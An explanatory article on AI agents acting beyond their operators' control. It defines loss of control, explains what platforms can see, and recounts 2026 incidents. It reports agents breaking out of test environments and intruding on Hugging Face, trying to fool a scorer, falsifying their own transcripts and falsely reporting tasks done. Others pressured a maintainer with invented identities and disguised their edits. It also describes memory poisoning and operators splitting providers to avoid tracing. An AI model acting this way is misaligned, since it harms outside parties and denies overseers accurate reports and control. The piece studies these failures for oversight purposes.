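# AI bots out of their operators' control: how platforms can detect them, respond and trace the harm to a person

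## How an AI bot account works and who can see what

A bot is an account or program that acts on an online platform without a person performing each action. A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An AI agent is a bot that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose its actions and software tools to carry them out. Both kinds normally have an operator, the person or organisation that started the bot and should be able to direct and stop it.

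A bot is out of control when its operator can no longer effectively control it. A platform that suspects this, such as a social network, wiki or code-hosting site, will have trouble confirming it because most of the records it would need are on other people's computers. One round of an agent's work shows why the records end up there.

### One cycle of an agent

In an invented example, Maria, an amateur botanist, runs an agent that answers questions on a gardening forum under the account name FernFinder. She rents a small server for it and pays a company for access to a language model. The server runs OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, stored memory, a scheduler and messaging services. Maria set this up in March and now mostly leaves it alone.

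A timer in the framework starts scheduled runs, because a language model has no clock and does nothing until a program calls it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scheduler is part of the "Gateway", a program that must be running on the server for any scheduled job to start. A new installation comes with one check every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, and the owner can edit, disable or remove it. Earlier versions used the name "heartbeat" for these checks, and much of the research still does.

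The framework then gathers all the text the model needs for the call, because the model retains nothing between calls. It starts with the instruction file, which sets the agent's role and manner. OpenClaw splits this into several files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one for operating rules, one for persona and tone and one describing the user, and the framework loads all three at the start of every session. Maria's files contain instructions to identify ferns, keep answers short and never advise anyone to eat a plant. The framework then adds the memory, which consists of daily notes and a longer-lived file of facts worth keeping.

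Next, a tool fetches new posts from the forum. In one, a member shares a photo of rows of brown dots on the underside of a fern leaf and asks which fungicide to buy.

The framework sends the instructions, the memory and the posts to the model provider. The model returns a request to use the publishing tool, with a draft reply explaining that the dots are spore cases and the plant is healthy. The framework checks that the request has the right form and runs the tool, which posts the reply with FernFinder's credentials. The framework then returns the result to the model, which can request another action or finish. Finally, the framework saves a record of the session, and the agent adds a note to its memory that it has answered this thread. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same sequence more technically, and *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) reduces it to observation, reasoning,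 action and memory update.

That last line in the memory is important. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and chat channels and ran them for two weeks. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. Fixing this took several days of rewording.

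Maria may notice none of this in the morning. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined early-2026 versions in which the chat window, by default, did not show the timed prompt or the tool calls that followed. When a check found nothing urgent, the bot sent no message.

She also can't assume that the instructions she wrote in March still govern the agent in June. Shapira and colleagues note that their agents could modify all of these files, including their own operating instructions. Outside text can also enter an agent's memory and instructions. Zhang and colleagues planted false claims on a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and found that ordinary memory-saving carried them into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%. Agents that joined the real Moltbook added a standing instruction to fetch a file from the site every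 four hours or more and follow it. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed out that this would be dangerous if the site's owner became dishonest or an intruder took over the site.

### The parties and their records

FernFinder's reply involves five roles. Maria is the operator. The account holder is the person whose name or email address is on the forum account. Here that is also Maria, but it could be an employer, a client or a friend who lent an old login. The model provider runs the language model. The host is the computer or cloud service that runs the agent's software, and the platform is the forum.

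The table shows what each party can usually record and what it can switch off when an agent runs on a rented server and uses a commercial model.

| Party | Instructions | Model calls | Network addresses | Payments | Public posts | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, including later edits | Yes, if the software keeps transcripts | The server's own | All the bills | Yes | The schedule, the software and the access keys |
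| Account holder, if someone else | No | No | Login notices at most | Only what they pay themselves | Yes | The platform account |
| Model provider | Whatever text arrives with each call | Yes, for a limited time | The address that calls come from | Billing details for the model account | Only drafts and posts that pass through the model | Access to its models |
| Host | Files on its disks, which it does not normally read | The connections, but not their encrypted contents | Yes | Billing details for the server | No | The machine |
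| Platform | No | No | The address that the account connects from | Only for paid features | Yes, with exact times and deletions | The account, its access keys and its posts |

The model provider has the fullest record of any outside company, because the bot's instructions are sent with its calls to the model, but it does not keep that record for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic deletes the inputs and outputs of its programming interface within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. Some customers negotiate no retention at all. If a forum complains after two months, the provider may have already deleted the record.

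Operators often have gaps in what they can see, even though their row looks complete. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent's own log holds only what the agent reports. Some providers also return the model's reasoning encrypted, so the operator sees a list of actions without the reasons for them. Shapira and colleagues document several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise. So an operator who claims not to have known what a bot was doing may be telling the truth.

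Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the split between the platform's records and the provider's an "observability gap". The affected service can see what the agent does but not the model calls or the account behind them. The provider can see the calls and the account but not the outside events that prompted the calls. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed an anomaly in one of its own evaluations. Nobody established whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

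One party can also hold more than one role. If Maria ran the software on a laptop at home, she would be her own host. A model provider can also run the whole agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that run on a schedule on the company's own service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the session transcripts stay there until the customer deletes them, unless the customer chooses to host the agent. This arrangement is the easiest for an investigator because one company holds most of the information in two rows of the table.

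### Switching off

The forum, the model provider and the host can each stop a different part of the bot's activity. If the forum suspends FernFinder, the timer on Maria's server still goes off every 30 minutes, and the agent can keep posting anywhere else it has an account. If the model provider closes Maria's account, the timer still goes off, but the agent gets no response from the model. If the host shuts down the machine, everything on it stops, but scheduled jobs can resume when the machine restarts because OpenClaw stores them in a database.

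An operator who stops a bot's current run may not have stopped the bot. In Hermes, an agent framework from Nous Research, stopping a run in progress can leave its schedule unchanged, so the next run starts on time. Disabling the one job the operator remembers setting up may not be enough either, because the agent can create, edit and remove scheduled jobs through one of its own tools, and an outside event, such as a comment on a piece of code, can start a job without a timer.

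### Several model providers, or none

So far Maria has used one model from one company, but she could use more. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an operator can name fallback models, and the framework can pass work to the next model when an attempt with the first times out. This feature is meant for reliability, but an operator with accounts at two companies might also use it to keep an agent running after one company cuts it off. Each company would then hold only part of the record. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, a coding agent, described switching between providers so that no single company could follow what the agent was doing.

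An operator can also download a model and run it on their own machine. No model provider then holds a record of model calls or billing details, and one fewer party can shut the bot off. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method for this reason. They argue that the exclusion matters little because operators, including malicious ones, prefer commercial services for their convenience and for the strongest models. The cases they cite fit that description, but someone had identified the provider in those cases, so agents on private machines would be less likely to appear among them. An openly available model can still have a provider, though, since many people use such models through a company that runs them and keeps account records.

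### What the platform is left with

The forum has FernFinder's posts, their times, an email address and a network address. If the agent uses a web browser, the forum may also have details of the browser and of how the agent moves through a page. A program that connects directly reveals less. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes the general constraint that a web service observes a client's interactions but has no direct access to the computation behind them.

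The three o'clock reply about fern spores could have come about in several ways. The timer may have started a routine check while Maria slept, or Maria may have been awake and told the agent to answer that particular question. Maria may have died in May, with her bank card still being charged for the server. Or a stranger may have stolen the agent's access keys and be building a reputation for helpfulness before using the account for something else. The forum's database could hold the same entry in all four cases, so the platform has to infer whether anyone is in control from patterns over time and from facts outside the posts.

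### Three separate questions

Much confusion about runaway bots comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether an account is a bot, whether a person ordered a particular action, and whether a person could stop it.

Moltbook, a site meant to admit only AI agents, showed how hard it can be to tell whether an AI runs an account. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone, counted 1.5 million registered agents and only 17,000 human owners. The report also found that people could post as agents, and that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

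Whether a person ordered an action is a matter of degree. Maria's standing instruction to identify ferns is not an order to publish this reply to this member. Here, "autonomous" describes an action that nobody ordered or approved individually. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) sorted 9,838 Moltbook accounts by the regularity of their posting times and classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. In the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues, people initiated most of the agents' actions. The scheduler was unreliable for part of the study, and people sometimes triggered checks by hand that should have run by themselves. These checks would have looked automatic to an outsider.

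Neither answer settles whether a person could stop the bot. The email agent that kept answering the same messages acted autonomously and against its owners' wishes, but they were able to correct it. The reverse can easily happen too. If someone orders an agent to post an advertisement every hour and then loses the password to the server, they ordered every post but can no longer stop them. Li's 15.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents were out of control. Most of the operators may have been able to stop their agents with one command, and the timing of a post doesn't show whether they could.

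## What it means for a bot to be out of control

Controlling a bot includes being able to see what it does, correct it and stop it. An operator can lose one of these abilities and keep the others, so a definition has to list them separately. For example, Maria could have a working off switch for FernFinder but not know what it posts, or have no way to correct it without shutting it down.

### Four abilities

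An operator in full control of a bot can do four things:

- know what the bot is doing, or find out on demand
- change what it does, by giving new instructions that take effect
- stop it, including runs due to start later
- revoke its access, by cancelling the passwords and keys that let it act on other people's services

Stopping the bot and revoking its access look the same from the forum because both end the posts, but revoking access leaves the program running. If Maria can't reach her server, she can still revoke access by changing the forum password.

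Knowing does not itself affect the bot, but without it the operator has no reason to use the other three. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, later generations of OpenAI's agents ran undetected for weeks, according to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's ability to shut them off was of little use during that time.

A bot is out of control when its operator can no longer effectively direct or stop it. Directing a bot means changing what it does. Revoking its access counts as stopping it, at least on the platform concerned. "Effectively" means that the operator can find out what is happening and act before the damage is done. An operator can have a kill command and still use it too late. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that most programmers have had a program run that they couldn't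 kill before it damaged their files.

Control therefore comes in degrees. Maria may be able to stop FernFinder within a minute if she is at her desk, or within a day if she is travelling. If she has lost the server's password, she may be able to stop it only by wiping the server. Whether a bot counts as out of control depends on what it can do before its operator stops it. A day's delay is acceptable for a bot that identifies ferns but not for one that moves money.

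Control is also relative to a person and a time. If a thief steals FernFinder's keys on Tuesday and Maria gets them back on Thursday, the bot was out of her control for those two days but under the thief's. A claim that a bot is "out of control" is incomplete unless it specifies whose control and when.

### Six cases

The table applies the test to six situations that a platform could easily confuse with one another.

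| Case | Know | Change | Stop | Revoke access | Out of the operator's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake the operator can correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unsupervised bot | Could, but does not look | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hijacked bot | Often not at first | Not reliably | Perhaps, at the server | Perhaps, if the old passwords still work | Yes, until the operator takes it back |
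| Orphaned bot | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bot that keeps acting against a stop order | Yes | No | Not by telling it to | Usually | Only if the other ways of stopping it also fail |
| Bot whose operator pretends it acts alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose FernFinder tells a dozen members that their diseased ferns are healthy, and the plants die. Maria reads the complaints and rewrites the bot's instructions, and the bad advice stops. The bot did harm while it was still under Maria's control, so the amount of harm a bot does doesn't show whether it is out of control.

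An unsupervised bot is one that its operator could direct or stop but does not watch. Maria hasn't looked at FernFinder since March, and as far as she knows, all four abilities are intact. She would discover that she had lost one only by trying to use it. A password may have expired, or the agent may have edited its own instruction file. Even if she sincerely says she can stop the bot, that is weaker evidence than a stop that worked. Dietterich argues in the AIhub discussion that no automation can safely run without people organised to monitor it, and he expects ordinary consumers to be unwilling to provide that monitoring. If that's right, platforms should expect many unsupervised bots.

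A hijacked bot is "out of control" in the sense that it is out of Maria's control, and she is the person the forum would write to. Somebody else may be controlling it very well. If an outsider only plants text in the bot's memory, Maria loses some of her ability to direct it but can still shut it down. An outsider who steals the keys takes more control from her.

An orphaned bot keeps running after its operator is no longer involved, and its answers may still be faultless. If Maria has died, she has none of the four abilities, but the host can still switch off the server and the forum can still close the account. An heir who finds her laptop unlocked might gain all four in an afternoon.

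The bot that ignores a stop order may do so for an ordinary reason, although it looks like the most alarming of the six. When Maria types "stop" into the chat window, her order is just more text for the model to process. It may not reach a run already under way, and the schedule may start another. If she can then kill the program or cancel its keys, she still controls the bot, though she has lost one way of stopping it. She has lost control if the bot keeps restoring its access faster than she can cancel it.

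Finally, an operator may have full control of the bot and deny it. They write or approve the posts but tell everyone that the AI acts alone, perhaps because an independent machine attracts more followers, or because they can blame it for what the posts do.

### An account its makers could not enter

An operator who has given up control of a bot can't easily prove it, since anyone who once held a password may have kept a copy. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Members of Nous Research and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, tried to solve this problem with an agent called TEE_HEE. It went live on Twitter, now X, on 29 October 2024, according to *truth of AI Agent*, a page by Phala, a company that supplied part of the software.

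The agent ran in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that hardware seals off so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter what happens inside. Its makers gave it the login details of an email account. The agent checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated inside the sealed area. It then did the same with the Twitter account, linked that account to the email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions. The makers could no longer get in, even through the "forgotten password" link. The hardware also issued a signed certificate that tied the Twitter account's name to a fingerprint of the software, so outsiders could compare that fingerprint with the published code. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

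The makers kept more control than the talk of setting a rock free suggests. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the credentials to a log, which would let the makers take the account back. They could also shut down the machine at any time. The language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledged that it relied on OpenRouter to handle the model's requests faithfully.

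TEE_HEE's makers kept two of the four abilities. They could know what the agent did, because its posts and code were public, and they could stop it. They had deliberately given up the other two for a week, so they couldn't change its behaviour or revoke its access to the account. TEE_HEE was therefore never out of their control in the sense used here. Stopping it early might have left nobody able to log in to the account, because the only copy of the password was inside the machine.

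The certificate also proved less than its makers' phrase "truly autonomous" suggests. People had written the agent's code and chosen its model. Outsiders could verify only that those people could not log in and post in its place, which rules out one way of faking autonomy but leaves others open.

This matters to platforms because the method has been repeated. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a service that takes over an X account so completely that its original user can no longer access or recover it. If a platform contacted the registered holder of such an account, the holder could truthfully say they can't log in, even though they arranged the lockout themselves.

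### "Someone can always unplug it"

A common objection holds that all this is confused, since a bot is a piece of software and people are always in charge of software. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People wrote the bot.
2. People deployed it.
3. Someone can unplug it.
4. A bot that someone can unplug is under control.
5. So no bot is ever out of control.

People wrote the bot's framework, trained its model and drafted its first instructions, but nobody wrote the reply about fern spores. Even when a programmer chose every rule, as with a scripted bot, having written the bot does not mean that anyone can control it now. Dietterich believes that some old computer viruses, all written by people, are still running on hardware that no one has retired.

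The premise about deployment has the same weakness and a second one, because a person who deploys an agent for one purpose has not deployed it for everything it goes on to do. OpenAI's staff started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but did so inside a test environment. The agents reached Hugging Face's networks "without the knowledge or approval of any human", according to *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

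The claim that someone can unplug the bot is much stronger, and so far the evidence mostly supports it. According to the same FAI commentary, the models never left OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have shut them down at any time. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from agents breaking into other systems and breaking out of their test environments, both of which have happened. Dietterich adds that if an agent has to call a language model for each decision, the model provider has a way to control it.

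Operators can unplug most bots today, but that isn't guaranteed. Somebody has to know that there is something to unplug, work out which agent it is and shut it down in time. Dietterich notes that agents carry access keys but have no cryptographic identity of their own, so a company may be able to shut an agent down without knowing which one to target. If an agent runs on a downloaded model, the model's provider can't shut it down. Dietterich also thinks it entirely possible that AI systems will build programs that persist as old computer viruses have.

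A bot can be out of control even if someone can unplug it. The host can shut down Maria's server after her death, but that does not put FernFinder under Maria's control. It barely puts the bot under the host's control, since the host doesn't know what FernFinder does and can't correct it. A car whose brakes have failed is out of its driver's control even if a ditch ahead will certainly stop it. Unplugging a bot also stops it entirely, without correcting anything it does. TEE_HEE's makers, for example, could end their agent's posts but couldn't fix an individual post.

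If control were defined so that any person anywhere with access to a power switch is enough, the argument's conclusion would nearly always be true. But it would not help a forum that wants to know whether writing to the operator will stop the posts.

### The word "rogue"

Much of this dispute is over the word "rogue". After the Hugging Face intrusion, headlines said that OpenAI's agent had "gone rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait and obscures the important issues. Moody still treats the incidents as serious and recounts them at length.

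Other critics are more concerned with blame. In *Going rogue*, a Fortune column, Ahmed (2026) argues that if the public believes agents act autonomously, it will lose sight of the responsibility of the people who build them. Ahmed quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, client and user can each claim not to know who is responsible. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the Associated Press warned journalists in September 2026 that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand, and advised them to explain what a system does and who built it.

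Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes the strongest claim, that AI can't take independent actions at all. Referring to later intrusions into government databases, Higgins says the behaviour companies reported was unexpected but not restricted. That may be true of those intrusions, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had intended the test environment to be isolated.

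Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has given the best-known defence of the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he accepts the word if it describes behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model developed malicious goals of its own. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed for the same article, disagrees, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hobbhahn answers that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do it. He has kept the term and uses it himself in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026).

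Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, objected to the word "rogue" because the models never formed an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts that they didn't, but compares the case with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that causes a catastrophe purely by pursuing the harmless goal its makers gave it. If that machine "didn't go rogue" either, Haggstrom argues, the phrase is no reason to relax. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise concedes that the AI did, in some sense, only what it was told, but argues that people who stop there have missed the point.

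Hobbhahn and Moody could agree on nearly every fact of the case, but they differ over what "rogue" suggests to a reader. The critics of the word have the stronger argument, since even its defenders have to begin by explaining which meaning they reject. A more practical objection for platforms is that Hobbhahn's sense of "rogue" covers whether a bot did what its makers intended, but not whether anyone can stop it. A bot that strays wildly from its instructions but halts at the first command is rogue in that sense, even though it is under control. FernFinder is out of control without being rogue, because it is politely answering for a woman who died in May.

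### Definitions of loss of control

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use "loss of control" for something larger than one forum account acting outside its operator's control. The definition closest to the four abilities is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology. The paper describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

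Like the test above, this definition depends on what the operator can do, but it also includes the ability to undo harm. That ability is useful to know about after an incident, but it is a poor test of control, because an operator with full control of a bot still can't unsend an email. The definition also requires the system to have departed from its authorised constraints. An orphaned bot may never do so, in which case a platform relying on this definition would overlook it.

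A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 uses a much broader definition. According to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a "loss-of-control scenario" in the bill includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction or operating beyond its intended scope. FernFinder's bad advice about diseased plants could qualify if it went against one of Maria's instructions, even though she fixed the problem the same morning.

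At the other extreme, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It explicitly distinguishes this from the unintended behaviour of present systems. Hardly any of the six cases would meet that standard. For example, a thief controls the hijacked bot, and a host can shut down the orphaned one at almost no cost.

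Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Maria's neglect of FernFinder is a little like the passive kind, but the passive kind concerns whole societies, and Maria could regain control by logging in.

Between these extremes, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues propose a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It runs from "Deviation", which they don't count as loss of control, through "Bounded" to "Strict" loss of control, which is permanent and affects every country. A misbehaving bot on one platform would presumably be a Deviation. The playbook adds that some contained deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

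Forum moderators and governments need different thresholds because they make different decisions. A moderator who waited for the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report* would never act against any bot. The moderator's threshold is too low for a government, which would be declaring emergencies every day. Evidence about one threshold shouldn't be used for the other either. A count of forum bots that their operators can't stop doesn't measure the risk to humanity, and operators may be failing to control their bots even if no catastrophe has occurred.

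### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked what makes control worth having. The term "meaningful human control" arose in debates about autonomous weapons (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential account of it, which sets two necessary conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), this condition is counterfactual, meaning that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. When FernFinder tells a member not to spray a healthy plant, it tracks the relevant reason only if it would have answered differently had the brown dots been a disease. A bot that calls every plant healthy would have given the same correct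 answer without tracking that reason.

These reasons can be more general than an order to take a particular action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted reasons by their distance from the system's action. An intention to send this draft now is close, while a general plan to help gardeners is remote. An agent that nobody prompts can therefore still track its operator's more distant reasons, and Maria might use this to defend leaving FernFinder alone for months.

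Under the tracing condition, a system's behaviour must be traceable to "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025). A system without such a person fails the condition, however intelligent it is. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) attributes the idea to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people can be held responsible for their decisions only if they understand and accept the mechanism that produced them.

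These conditions and the four abilities can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a bot is under control. A spammer who watches, adjusts and can instantly stop a bot that cheats pensioners has all four abilities. But the bot fails the tracking condition on the reading set out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which counts the reasons that ought to guide the system rather than the owner's actual motives. Conversely, the orphaned FernFinder may go on tracking good reasons for months, and one could even trace its conduct to Maria's understanding in March, though nobody alive can direct it.

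The four abilities are a better basis for a platform's first decision, because someone can check them. The forum can ask Maria to pause the bot for an hour and see whether it stops. It has no comparable way to test whether FernFinder responds to moral reasons, or whether Maria truly understands what she started. The tracing condition does cover a problem that the four abilities miss, though. An operator who has all the controls but doesn't understand what the agent can do will not know when to use them.

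### Control and responsibility

Tracing starts with who has causal control of a bot and ends with who is responsible for what it did. A person has causal control if they can affect the bot's behaviour. They are responsible if they deserve blame or owe a remedy for that behaviour. A person can have either one without the other.

If Maria protected her server with the password "fern123" and a thief guessed it, she has lost control of FernFinder and is partly responsible for what the thief does with it. Her host can shut the machine down in seconds, but few people would blame the host for posts it had no reason to know about. In the AIhub discussion, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared talk of rogue agents to the excuse of a person who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, after it bites a child, protests that the dog is so wild. The owner really has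 lost control of the dog, and is blamed for losing it.

The argument that no bot is ever out of control because someone can unplug it gets much of its appeal from confusing control with responsibility. People who make it are often defending the sound principle that somebody should answer for what a bot does, and they fear that admitting a loss of control would excuse that person. But an operator can lose control of a bot and still be responsible for it, although the extent of their legal responsibility depends on the rules of liability. Operators who pretend that a bot acts alone rely on the same confusion. Even if their claim were true, it would be a poor excuse, because someone still set the bot running with no means of stopping it.

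## Documented cases of agents acting beyond their operators' control

In the best-documented cases of 2026, operators could still stop their agents but didn't know what the agents were doing. Most of these cases began in laboratory tests, where the people in charge kept detailed records and later published what went wrong. They show how control fails, but not how often this happens among ordinary bots like FernFinder.

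### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

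The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They left their test environment, reached the internet and shared what they learned on an improvised message board inside one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

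Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

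Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's own summary, which appears in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. The earliest took place on other companies' machines, and the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems on Saturday 11 July. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. They also took internal credentials and, according to OpenAI, four private code repositories.

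Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then closed the weakness, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When they tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial language models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

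When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that the intruder was an autonomous agent system but didn't know whose it was. The system's model could have been a commercial one with its protections bypassed or a downloaded one with no protections.

The table sets out what each company noticed and did, mostly from their own reports.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
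| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over the internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their credentials | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
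| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break in; Hugging Face locks out the last of them on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A third alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to stop the test | |
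| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI had three chances to recognise the problem before the attack. It admits that the leaders who handled incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July. On 17 July, it was still asking whether it was one of the victims.

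The companies identified the intruder on 20 July by comparing records. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed the connection the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported.

OpenAI lost the first of the four abilities, knowing what its agents were doing, for about twelve days, from 8 to 20 July. It also had limited ability to change their behaviour. The test's instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness, but many of them tried extremely hard to get around that rule. After OpenAI took down the first message board, agents built another within three days.

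OpenAI never lost the ability to stop the agents. Staff began shutting down the test on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI believed it had shut down the research model and closely related models by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI could do little to revoke the agents' access, because the agents were using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face and its users. Only Hugging Face could lock them out of its systems, and most of the agents had stopped by the time it did. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this was presumably a coincidence.

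The two companies and the outside researchers disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's account is similar. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, conclude that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. The agents were working on the false assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

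That belief led some agents to tamper with their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent falsified the recorded result of an action. The examples they found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but an operator who relies on an agent's transcript can no longer assume it is accurate.

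The outside researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's handling of the incident from the investigation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but the account of what OpenAI knew and when comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

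### The AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of its agents had been acting against real people and organisations. It had been comparing two simulated computer networks by setting agents a security challenge on each. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions.

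In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

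AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents used this access in ways AISI hadn't foreseen, rather than escaping from the test environment. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people because it hadn't been clear that they needed this instruction. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but others misbehaved with instructions that worked.

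AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so it did not notice the problem for up to three days, from 25 to 28 July. A general security system then flagged unusual data leaving one machine, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The agents left accounts and messages on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Later agents found some of this material and used it. AISI then needed GitHub's help to remove what remained. A platform that stops one agent may therefore also need to remove anything it left that other agents could use.

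Ten in 122 runs is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the models differed widely. Nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds, with 17 actions between them. Only one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol did, with two actions. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

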